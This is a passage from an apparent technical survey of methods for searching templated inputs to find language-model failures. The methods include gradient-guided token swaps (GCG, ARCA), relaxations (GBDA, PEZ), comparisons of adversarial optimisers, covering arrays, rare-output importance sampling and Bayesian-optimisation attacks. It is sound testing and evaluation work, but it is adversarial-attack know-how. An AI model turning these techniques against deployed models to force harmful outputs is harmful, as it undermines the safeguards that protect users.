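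The gradient still helps in larger problems. With 200 slots that each allow 50 tokens, as in the last column, it saves more than 9,000 queries per step. Long inputs don't change the ratio, but avoiding each query saves more compute. In a 5,000-token document with ten slots, testing all 40 swaps means processing 200,000 tokens, while a gradient takes as much compute as processing 15,000.

Objectives summed over many examples have a similar effect. To find one word that causes errors in 1,000 sentences, a search needs 1,000 queries for each swap, or 40,000 for a step with 40 swaps. Computing a gradient over all the sentences takes as much compute as 3,000 queries, and checking the ten best swaps brings the total to 13,000. The gradient's estimates may also be more reliable here, because their errors on individual sentences can partly cancel out. A gradient can also help a random sampler choose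 which swaps to propose.

Gradients can also rank the ten slots by importance, which takes 3 queries instead of the 10 needed to delete each word in turn. This slightly reduces the maximum for the whole search, from 50 queries to 43, and avoids the broken sentences that deletion produces.

### Averaging gradients over several tokens

The "green" example went wrong because the gradient was informative only near "blue". *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm called ARCA, which updates one position at a time.

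1. Put several random tokens in the position, one after another, and compute the gradient at each.
2. Average these gradients and use the result to rank every token in the vocabulary.
3. Run the model on the best-ranked tokens and keep the one with the highest exact score.
4. Go on to the next position, and keep cycling until the score is high enough or the budget runs out.

Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging gradients over several tokens reduces noise and approximates the score better far from the current token. In their tests, averaging worked better than using a single gradient at the current token. In the colour example, the gradient is (1, −0.5) at four of the tokens and (1, 2.5) at "green", so the average over all five is (1, 0.1). Using the average moves "green" from last place to joint second with "black", at +0.36, behind "red" at +0.62.

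ARCA's averaging of gradients at random tokens makes sense only when those tokens are a small sample of the possible ones. Computing the gradient at a token such as "green" begins with a forward pass on the sentence containing it, and that pass gives the token's exact score. In a slot with five tokens, averaging over all of them would take 15 queries to estimate scores that the forward passes had already given.

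ARCA's second feature matters when the search also chooses the model's output, for example to find French prompts that the model continues in English. One forward pass gives the exact probability of each possible output token, given the text before it. ARCA uses these probabilities for that part of the score and gradients only for the rest. A plain gradient misses that part and is zero for the last output token. A search that varies only the input, like most template searches, doesn't need this correction.

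### Mixing tokens and rounding back

A continuous relaxation gives each slot a set of weights on its allowed tokens, which add up to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. The input to the colour slot might be 60% "blue" and 40% "red". The score changes smoothly with the weights, so the program can follow the gradient to improve all the slots together, then choose real tokens at the end. On the running template, this means adjusting 50 numbers, five for each slot. Tokens outside the template's lists have no weights, so the program doesn't need a separate mask to exclude them.

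GBDA, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats the weights as probabilities and tries to raise the average score of inputs drawn from them. Drawing a token is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so GBDA replaces it with a Gumbel-softmax sample. The program stores a number θ for each token, adds random noise *G* to each, and computes the weights

*w*(*v*) = *e*^((θ(*v*) + *G*(*v*))/τ) / Σ *e*^((θ(*u*) + *G*(*u*))/τ), summed over the tokens *u* in the slot.

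The temperature τ controls how close the sample comes to a single token. If two tokens have scores of 1.0 and 0.5 after noise is added, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature keeps the input close to real text but makes the gradients unstable. PEZ, a related method, updates an unconstrained vector in each slot and projects it onto a real token's embedding at every step.

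The mixed input may score well where no nearby sentence does. Take the small network from the discussion of interval bounds, in which two slots supply *a* and *b* and the output is

max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

The score is 1 if exactly one of the two slots holds a 1, and 0 if both or neither do. If *a* and *b* are the weights on token 1 in each slot, the relaxed input *a* = *b* = 0.6 scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Choosing the more heavily weighted token in each slot gives *a* = *b* = 1, which scores 0. Jones and colleagues used this rounding rule when they evaluated GBDA.

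In principle, rounding one slot at a time avoids the loss. If each slot independently holds a 1 with probability 0.6, the average score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Fixing *a* at 0 raises the average to 0.6, and then fixing *b* at 1 raises it to 1. Choosing the token with the highest average score for each slot never lowers the average, because the best token's average is at least as high as the average over all the slot's tokens.

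But the program has to estimate those averages with real queries. Taking 20 samples for each of the 50 tokens in the running template would require 1,000 queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a simpler remedy in their tests of GBDA. They drew 100 complete inputs from the final probabilities and kept the best one.

Relaxation is of little use for a small template. With the ten samples per step that Ben-Tov and Sharif used, each GBDA step takes about 30 queries, so 100 steps take about 3,000. A beam search of width 8 takes at most half as many and evaluates only real sentences.

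### Comparisons at equal compute

Panfilov and colleagues compared 33 published methods on a neutral task. Each method had to find, within 10¹⁷ operations, 15 input tokens that would make a model produce ten randomly chosen output tokens. The table gives the mean loss over five open models for ten of the methods. The loss is based on the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so lower is better.

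| Method | How it searches | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | GCG with gradients carried over from earlier steps | 3.85 |
| GCG | gradient shortlist, exact checks | 4.43 |
| PGD | relaxation | 4.44 |
| ADC | relaxation that gradually concentrates on single tokens | 4.47 |
| ARCA | averaged gradients, one position at a time | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | one gradient, one position at a time | 9.24 |
| GBDA | relaxation with Gumbel-softmax | 11.01 |
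| PEZ | relaxation with projection at every step | 11.21 |
| PRS | random search without gradients | 12.33 |
| BEAST | beam search without gradients | 13.58 |

GBDA and PEZ did badly, but PGD and ADC matched GCG, so relaxation alone can't explain the poor results. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of rounding from other weaknesses in GBDA and PEZ. The ranking also depends on the model. ARCA beat GCG on both Gemma models. ADC reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma 2 2B but 8.62 on Qwen 2.5 7B, where GCG reached 7.62.

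Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Automatically tuning GCG's settings reduced its mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the best untuned method's 3.23. Tuning ADC the same way made it worse on average, because the tuning used only Qwen and the new settings worked poorly on some other models.

Panfilov and colleagues then had AI coding agents write new optimisers, starting from the published ones. The best two written by Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly recombined existing ideas, tied at a mean loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method. On Llama 2 7B, however, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, both slightly worse than ordinary GCG's 4.15.

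Another agent, GPT-5.5, started its search with the ten target tokens already in the 15-token input. Its loss on new targets for Qwen was 0.04, while all 33 published methods averaged at least 4 on that model, so the published optimisers had missed much better inputs.

TROPT combines such methods in one software framework, where a tester can change the model, loss, optimiser or input template separately. It defines the problem as optimising a single string between a fixed beginning and a fixed end, and it allows the vocabulary to be restricted. A template with scattered slots fits this definition if the string runs from the first slot to the last and each position occupied by fixed text allows only one token.

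Ben-Tov and Sharif used the framework to rank 14 optimisers on four language models. Each run used 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to search for 20 free tokens that made a chosen response likely. PAL, a variant of GCG with smaller batches, had the best average rank at about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5 and GCG at about 4.5. Differences in average rank of less than 1.48 were not statistically significant.

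RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had a rank of about 5, within the margin of error of GCG's. This is the most relevant result for templates. RAL tests 32 random changes per step, while a GCG step takes as much compute as 515 queries, so RAL can take about 16 steps for each GCG step. Many small steps apparently made up for the missing gradient, even with a whole vocabulary to choose from. PAL did better than RAL, but it also used batches four times as large, so the difference doesn't isolate the value of the gradient.

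These budgets are far larger than a template search needs. For a model with 8 billion parameters and inputs of 50 tokens, 3 × 10¹⁷ operations correspond to about 375,000 queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the optimisers at a thirtieth of that budget, about 12,500 queries. This ranking agreed only moderately with the one at the full budget (rank correlation 0.58), and beam searches did relatively better at the smaller budget. Even the smaller budget is eight times the maximum number of queries for a beam search of width 8 on the running template.

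Another way to save compute is to avoid the backward pass. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula that predicts the gradient from numbers the model computes partway through a forward pass. This made GCG run about 1.5 to 3 times as fast. By the operation count above, gradients account for only 3 of the 515 queries in a standard GCG step, so they must have taken up a much larger share of the running time in these tests, because of either smaller batches or overheads that the count leaves out. For the running template, a predicted gradient would save at most 3 of the 43 queries in a full step, and the tester would first have to train the predictor for that model and objective.

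Better programming can save as much time. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG took about 60 minutes for 500 steps, while a widely used implementation took 149 minutes with the same settings and reached a similar loss.

The ADAPT algorithm of Cardoso and colleagues relies less on the gradient. It starts with several separate beam searches, then alternates at random between trying gradient-guided swaps and trying tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps the groups of prompts from displacing one another. On 486 latents, ADAPT found a stronger activation than GCG did for 70.4% and a stronger one than beam search alone did for 84.0%.

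Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text, so the random draws had a large effect. In 62% of cases, starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens. Both findings favour using the query budget for several starts. On the running template, ten local searches from different random assignments, with ten moves each, take about 4,000 queries and need no gradients.

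## Random, importance-weighted and adaptive sampling

Greedy, beam and gradient-guided searches favor high-scoring inputs, so the failures they find don't show how common failures are. A uniform random sample can be used to estimate that, and it requires only labels from the model. Random sampling doesn't use scores, so decoys can't misdirect it.

### Uniform sampling and the 3/*N* rule

To sample the running template uniformly, pick one of the five tokens at random in each slot. (If the template has constraints, discard any assignment that breaks one and draw again.) Suppose a share *p* of the search space fails. One draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* independent draws include at least one failure is

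1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If a fraction *p* of inputs succeed, the number of random draws *N* needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one success is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. If one input in a million succeeds, that is 2,995,731 draws, which take about 50 minutes at 1,000 queries a second.

Failures are much more common than that if they depend on only a few slots. If "red" and "Rome" together cause a failure whatever the other eight slots hold, one assignment in 25 fails.

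| Slots that must hold one particular token | Success density | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 373 |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 1,871 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 | 29.3 million |

A beam search of width 8 can drop both "red" and "Rome" in its first round and miss this failure after more than a thousand queries, while 74 random draws would probably find it. The figure in the last row exceeds the size of the search space because random draws can repeat assignments. A program that never repeats an assignment needs about 9.3 million draws, which is nearly as many as running them all.

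When a sample contains no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the density. Setting (1 − *p*)ᴺ to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of the assignments failed, at least 95% of such samples would have contained a failure. (Counting scores above some threshold instead of failures turns this into a bound on a percentile.)

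But 0.3% of the running template is about 29,000 assignments, so this result doesn't show whether a failure exists. Lowering the limit below one assignment would take 29.3 million draws, three times as many queries as enumeration.

Estimating the density of failures takes more draws than finding one failure. The relative error is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one input in a million fails, seeing that many takes about 100 million draws.

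### Covering every pair or triple of tokens

A random sample repeats some pairs of tokens before it reaches others. The running template has 45 pairs of slots with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 pairs of tokens, and it takes about 246 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. A covering array of strength *t* is a list of assignments in which every choice of *t* slots shows every combination of their tokens at least once. An array of strength 2 therefore covers all the pairs, and it does so with far fewer inputs than random sampling.

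For three slots with two tokens each, four of the eight assignments cover every pair:

| Age | Colour | City |
|---|---|---|
| young | blue | Paris |
| young | red | Rome |
| old | blue | Rome |
| old | red | Paris |

Any two columns of this table contain all four combinations.

According to NIST, the smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown except for pairs of two-token slots. For ten slots, the smallest array that covers all pairs has 21 to 24 inputs with four tokens per slot, and 29 to 38 with five. The upper bounds come from *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010), which lists arrays of 24 and 38 inputs for twelve slots. Dropping two columns leaves arrays for ten. The lower bounds come from *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), which gives 21 and 29 as the exact minimums for seven slots, and ten slots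 can't need fewer.

At most 391 inputs are needed to cover all triples in the running template. Colbourn and colleagues give a 393-input array for ten slots of six tokens, and removing one token from every slot saves at least two inputs. The true minimum may be much lower.

Covering arrays grow slowly as slots are added. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists the sizes of arrays that cover every combination of tokens in any four slots, with six possible tokens per slot. These arrays have 3,713 inputs for ten slots and 6,015 for twenty, while the number of possible assignments rises from 60 million to 3.7 quadrillion. For the 20-slot template with five tokens per slot, as few as 45 inputs cover every pair of tokens in any two slots.

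*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS, PICT and CASA. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, describes how to build arrays from the standard tables of the smallest known sizes. If a template has constraints, every input in the array must satisfy them.

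A pair array is certain to catch a failure that two tokens cause whatever the other slots hold, but it can miss a failure that needs three. If "red" and "Rome" cause a failure only when the driver is "young", the array may contain "red" and "Rome" together just once, in a sentence about an old driver. A pair array of 38 inputs leaves out at least 87 of the 125 combinations of any three slots, and a triple array of 391 inputs leaves out at least 234 of the 625 combinations of any four.

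*TestifAI* (2026) points out that using a covering array as the only test assumes that most failures come from interactions among a few slots. The evidence for this comes mainly from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures. This figure may not carry over to neural networks, because a neural network combines all the slots, while a conventional program often branches on a few conditions at a time. The 2018 paper describes covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing.

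*M³-Test* (2026) uses covering arrays to test models that answer questions about images. What an array guarantees depends on how the tester divides an input into slots. If each altered image is a token in one slot and each altered question is a token in another, covering all pairs requires running every combination of image and question. Splitting each alteration into its type and severity gives more slots with shorter lists, which allows a smaller array. *M³-Test* also runs the complete set of inputs to count the failures that the reduced set misses. A tester could do the same on a 10-slot template before relying on an array for a 20-slot one.

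### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws failures more often than uniform sampling does, then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*a*) be the original probability of drawing assignment *a*, which is 1/9,765,625 for the running template. Let *F*(*a*) be 1 if the model fails on *a* and 0 otherwise. For any other distribution *Q* that gives every failing assignment some chance,

density = Σ *P*(*a*) *F*(*a*) = Σ *Q*(*a*) × [*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)] × *F*(*a*).

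The right-hand side is an average over draws from *Q*. A tester can therefore sample from *Q*, score each failure *P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*) and every other draw 0, and average the scores. The estimate is right on average for any such *Q*, but its accuracy depends on the choice of *Q*.

Suppose six slots have five possible tokens each, and the model fails only when every slot holds one particular token. The failure density is then 1 in 15,625. Let *Q* pick the failure-causing token with probability 0.6 in each slot, and each of the other four with probability 0.1. A draw fails with probability 0.6⁶ = 4.7%, and each failure has weight (0.2/0.6)⁶ = 1/729. Multiplying 4.7% by 1/729 recovers the density of 1 in 15,625. A thousand draws from *Q* contain about 47 failures and give an estimate of the density to within about 14%. Uniform sampling would need about 765,000 draws for the same accuracy.

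A poor *Q* gives worse estimates than plain random sampling. If *Q* favours a wrong token in all six slots and gives each right token probability 0.1, only one draw in a million fails, and its weight is 64. Nearly every sample then contains no failures and gives an estimate of zero, while the rare sample that contains one gives an estimate far too high.

### Two ways to choose the sampling distribution

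*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the probability that a chosen token has the highest logit when the input is random. It uses gradients to find a good sampling distribution *Q*. For a two-label template, the tester could replace the target token's logit with the wrong label's logit minus the right label's.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the slots independent and changes only the probability of each token. It gives token *v* in slot *i* an effect *s*ᵢ(*v*), an estimate of how much that token raises the target logit, and samples from

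*Q*ᵢ(*v*) ∝ *P*ᵢ(*v*) *e*^(*s*ᵢ(*v*)/*T*).

The temperature *T* controls how far *Q* moves away from *P*. If "red" has an effect of 1 and the other four colours have 0, then "red" has probability 0.65 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.23 at *T* = 5. The effects and *Q* depend on each other, so the method refines them together.

1. Set every effect to 0, so that *Q* equals *P*.
2. Draw 256 inputs from *Q* and run the model forward and backward on each.
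3. Record the average weight *P*/*Q* over the batch, counting inputs that don't produce the target as 0.
4. Average the gradient of the target logit over the batch, for every token in every slot.
5. Update the effects with a running average in which each earlier batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next, and compute the new *Q*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 256 batches, then average the 256 recorded estimates.

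This uses 65,536 (2¹⁶) inputs. Because ITGIS treats the slots separately, it can't favour "red" only in sentences that also contain "Rome".

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it weights whole inputs by their target logit *M*(*a*):

*Q*(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*) *e*^(*M*(*a*)/*T*).

Drawing from this distribution directly requires computing *M* for every assignment, so MHIS takes a random walk that visits each assignment in proportion to *Q*.

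1. Start from a random assignment *a*.
2. Pick a slot at random and compute the gradient of the target logit there.
3. Propose a new token *v* for that slot, with probability proportional to *P*ᵢ(*v*) *e*^(*g*(*v*)/*T*), where *g*(*v*) is the gradient's entry for *v*. Call the resulting assignment *b*.
4. Move to *b* with probability min(1, *r*), where *r* is *Q*(*b*)/*Q*(*a*) times the probability of proposing *a* from *b*, divided by the probability of proposing *b* from *a*. Otherwise stay at *a*.
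5. Discard the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and record every later assignment.

The proposal in step 3 adapts GCG to random sampling. Step 4 sometimes accepts a lower logit, so the walk can leave a local optimum. Step 4 also corrects for the use of gradients, which makes some moves more likely to be proposed than their reverse.

The weights *P*/*Q* contain an unknown constant, which MHIS estimates from the same walk. The final estimate simplifies to the sum of *e*^(−*M*(*a*)/*T*) over the recorded inputs that produce the target, divided by the same sum over all recorded inputs. (The last line of the published pseudocode prints the weight upside down, but the main text has it right.)

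With five tokens per slot, the walk can work without gradients by proposing one of the 40 single-slot changes at random and accepting it with probability min(1, *e*^(Δ/*T*)), where Δ is the change in the logit. Each step takes one query, and the program rejects any move that breaks a constraint.

### Results on three small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including Python code, English words, Spanish text and hexadecimal strings. Two distributions resemble restricted templates. One begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The other follows the pattern "A for … R for … C for …", where each blank holds a random word beginning with the letter before it.

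To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, too few for uniform sampling to find most of the targets even once. They developed the methods on four distributions and finalised them before testing on the other four.

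The table shows the average loss for each model. The loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q* is the estimate. This is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The first column shows the loss from always giving the best constant answer, which stands in for uniform sampling.

| Model | Constant | Normal curve | Recombined activations | ITGIS | MHIS |
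|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but a loss of 1.48 is still equivalent to every estimate being about 11 times too high. ITGIS led on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton suggest that this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results on the "A for …" template fit this explanation. ITGIS's loss rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, while MHIS's fell from 1.23 to 0.55. But even with four layers, ITGIS beat MHIS on three of the eight distributions.

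The budgets were not quite equal. MHIS used 98,304 calls per target and discarded a third of them, and both importance-sampling methods also needed backward passes. If a gradient takes as much compute as three queries, as estimated earlier, MHIS used the equivalent of about 295,000 queries per target.

### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling returns zero if it never draws a failing input. Activation extrapolation models the network's activations, so it can estimate the probability of an output that no sampled input produced. The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit, and it barely beat a constant estimate. The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recombines parts of the activations.

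1. Run the model on *n* = 65,536 random inputs and save the final activation from each, the vector that the model multiplies by a matrix to get its logits.
2. Shift and rescale these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector, in these new coordinates, that would make the target token win.
4. Split each saved vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
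5. Combine every part with every remainder, and report the share of the *n*² combinations in which the target wins.

Suppose the target wins only if the part and the remainder each take a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, the target wins on one input in 100 million, so a sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no wins. But the sample would contain six or seven suitable parts and as many suitable remainders. Pairing every sampled part with every sampled remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 win, so the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸, which is correct.

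QLD works only if the two parts are independent, but rescaling merely makes them uncorrelated. With many more samples, QLD improved but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, so the independence assumption must reduce its accuracy. QLD has a practical advantage because it reuses the same 65,536 runs for all the targets, while ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for each one.

For a template with two labels, QLD as described gives no advantage over uniform sampling. The wrong label wins whenever the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary. QLD splits each activation along the shortest vector that crosses this boundary, which is perpendicular to it, so the remainder has no effect on which label wins. Recombining the parts therefore reproduces the share of failures in the original sample. To gain an advantage, a tester would have to split the activations along a different direction.

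Extrapolation also produces no failing input for the tester to examine. Its advantage is greatest where search is hopeless, as in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Newer estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the 2024 methods on the same models and distributions. ITGIS and MHIS often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The original loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays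 finite at zero and doesn't need this adjustment.

They also propose an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those with the highest scores, and copies them to restore the population. It then moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold until the target token is the model's top prediction. The product of the fractions kept in each round is the estimated probability. If each round keeps half, the estimate after 30 rounds is about one in a billion.

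Which estimator is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates matter about equally, splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates matter much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting samples from a fitted distribution of activations instead of the real one, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to a poor fit in the tails.

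Splitting could also run directly on a template, with single-slot changes as the random moves. If each round replaces the lower-scoring half of a population of 1,000 with copies of the rest, the search would reach failures as rare as one in 9,765,625 after about 23 rounds. With ten steps per copy in each round, the run would need about 116,000 queries, and it would produce failing inputs. This can work only if scores rise as the changes bring an input closer to failure.

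Three other methods from 2026 deal with a fixed prompt whose output varies from run to run. They could reduce the amount of repeated sampling needed when a model fails on an input only some of the time.

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the outputs. For most prompts, 1,000 samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.
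- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a random walk over whole completions, proposing an edit at each step and accepting or rejecting it.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished outputs that look likely to reach the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations.

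### Thompson sampling over prompt formats

Scoring an assignment sometimes takes more than one query. If the slots control the layout of a prompt, for example, the score may be the model's accuracy over a thousand questions. A tester can then run a few questions on every layout and use the remaining queries for the most promising ones. This is a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play next.

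In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched for the prompt layouts that give a model its highest and lowest accuracy. Their template varies separators, spacing, capitalisation and item numbering but keeps the meaning fixed. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE … ANSWER …". They call the gap between the best and worst accuracy the spread.

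Their program, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling.

1. For each format, count the right and wrong answers so far. These counts define a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, which is wide at first and narrows as answers accumulate.
2. Draw one possible accuracy at random from each format's distribution.
3. Run the format with the highest draw on 20 new questions and update its counts.
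4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the other half to look for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

Suppose one format has answered 18 of 20 questions correctly and another 12 of 20. With a uniform prior on each format's accuracy, a random draw from the second format's posterior would exceed a draw from the first's in about one round in 60. The program therefore rarely tests the second format but doesn't rule it out.

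Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations. With 51,200, Thompson sampling came within 1 percentage point of the true spread on average over 31 tasks. Dividing the evaluations equally among formats came within 4 points. UCB, another bandit method, adds a bonus to formats it has tried less and came within 11 points. It may have done worse because its bonus is so large. After 80 questions per format, the bonus is still about 60 points, which would outweigh most differences in accuracy.

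With 320 formats and 40,000 evaluations per task, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, although the two models' answers were scored differently. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may be less sensitive to formatting.

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether local search would work in this space. They took chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected from random ordering. They concluded that local search may be ineffective because small changes give no consistent direction to follow. However, they measured each accuracy on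 only 250 questions, and sampling noise would also push the result towards 33.3%.

### Bayesian optimisation over tokens

A bandit method treats every format as unrelated to the others. It doesn't help when the running template gives each assignment a fixed score, because one query is enough to measure that score and provides no information about the other assignments. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of tested assignments to predict the scores of similar ones.

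Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, make these predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested assignment an expected score and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar assignments have similar scores, and measures the similarity of *a* and *b* by multiplying together a factor for each slot in which they differ:

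similarity(*a*, *b*) ∝ Π *e*^(−1/β(*i*)), over the slots *i* where *a* and *b* differ.

The program estimates β(*i*) from the results, and a larger β(*i*) means that slot *i* matters less. If β is 1 for the colour slot and 10 for the weekday slot, changing the colour multiplies the similarity by 0.37, while changing the weekday multiplies it by 0.90. The program therefore identifies the important slots during the search, without first using queries to rank them.

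To choose the next query, the program calculates each candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.42. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.002. Another with a predicted score of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has an expected improvement of 0.031, so the program tries it first despite the lower prediction.

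The candidates are the single-slot changes to the best assignment found so far. The program picks several that differ from each other, runs them at once, and then updates its predictions. For long texts, it works on one block of words at a time and fits the model to a subset of past results, because fitting time grows with the cube of the number of results. After finding a failure, it looks for another failure that is closer to the original.

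The table compares this method with older searches on BERT by success rate and average number of queries. All the searches use the same lists of substitutes.

| Older search and source of substitutes | Data | Older search | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking, WordNet | News | 57.1%, 367 queries | 77.4%, 217 queries |
| Importance ranking, word vectors | News | 84.7%, 346 queries | 96.0%, 154 queries |
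| Particle swarm, HowNet | News | 67.2%, 65,860 queries | 70.8%, 5,176 queries |
| Importance ranking, WordNet | Film reviews | 82.0%, 143 queries | 88.3%, 94 queries |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | Film reviews | 90.9%, 6,299 queries | 90.9%, 403 queries |

Many of these queries went into reducing the number of changed words. Without that final stage, the fourth row's search needed only 25 queries per review to reach the same success rate. Scores in these search spaces must therefore be structured enough to predict, unlike the accuracies of the prompt formats. But the main comparisons don't show that Bayesian optimisation is the best use of a larger budget, because they leave out beam search and full greedy search, which also succeed more often than importance ranking.

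The method suits a template better when queries are slow or expensive. On a small model at 1,000 queries a second, a beam search of width 8 finishes the running template in 1.5 seconds, so fitting a statistical model between batches would probably take longer than the queries it saves. On a large model that writes long answers, at about five cents a query, the beam search could cost $75, while 100 well-chosen queries would cost $5.

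## Finding the smallest change that flips an output

A search for any failure can stop when the label changes, regardless of how many slots it has changed, but a search for a minimal counterfactual must then check whether a smaller change would also flip the label. Otherwise, unnecessary edits can make irrelevant slots look relevant. Suppose a greedy search on the running template changes the weekday, then the colour, then the city, and the label flips at the third step. If changing the city alone would also have flipped it, the result wrongly suggests that the weekday and the colour matter.

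### Searching in order of distance

The exact method runs the model on every input at edit distance 1 from the original, then every input at distance 2, and so on until the output flips. No smaller change flips the output, because the method has already tested them all. It needs only labels from the model.

The first three rounds on the running template take 40, 720 and 7,680 queries. If the smallest flip changes three slots, the search takes between 761 and 8,440 queries, or at most eight and a half seconds at 1,000 queries a second. On a large model at five cents an answer, the search could cost about $420. Output probabilities can help the program reach a flip earlier within a round, but the program still has to finish every earlier round to prove that the flip is minimal. If the first three rounds produce no flip, any flip must change at least four slots.

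Running a heuristic search first can reduce the number of inputs left to check. If a beam search finds a flip with three changes, only the 760 inputs with one or two changes still need checking.

### Undoing needless edits

When even that is too expensive, a tester can shorten a heuristic's result by undoing its changes one at a time.

1. Put the original token back in one of the changed slots and run the model.
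2. If the label is still flipped, leave the original token there. Otherwise, restore the change.
3. Continue until the program has tried to undo each remaining change without success.

With ten changed slots, this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 queries. The result is locally minimal, so undoing any one of the remaining changes loses the flip.

A locally minimal edit may still not be the smallest. Suppose the original sentence has a "young" driver, a "blue" parcel and the city "Paris", and the model outputs "negative" only if the city is "Rome", or if the driver is "old" and the parcel is "red". A search returns "old", "red" and "Rome", and a program then tries to undo these changes one at a time. If it restores "Paris" first, the output is still "negative", so it keeps "Paris". Undoing either "old" or "red" would then lose the flip, so the program stops with two changes, although "Rome"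 alone would have been enough. If it starts by undoing "old" or "red", it ends with "Rome" alone.

Trying several orders solves the problem here. But if the search had returned only "old" and "red", no order would lead to "Rome", because the procedure never tries a new token.

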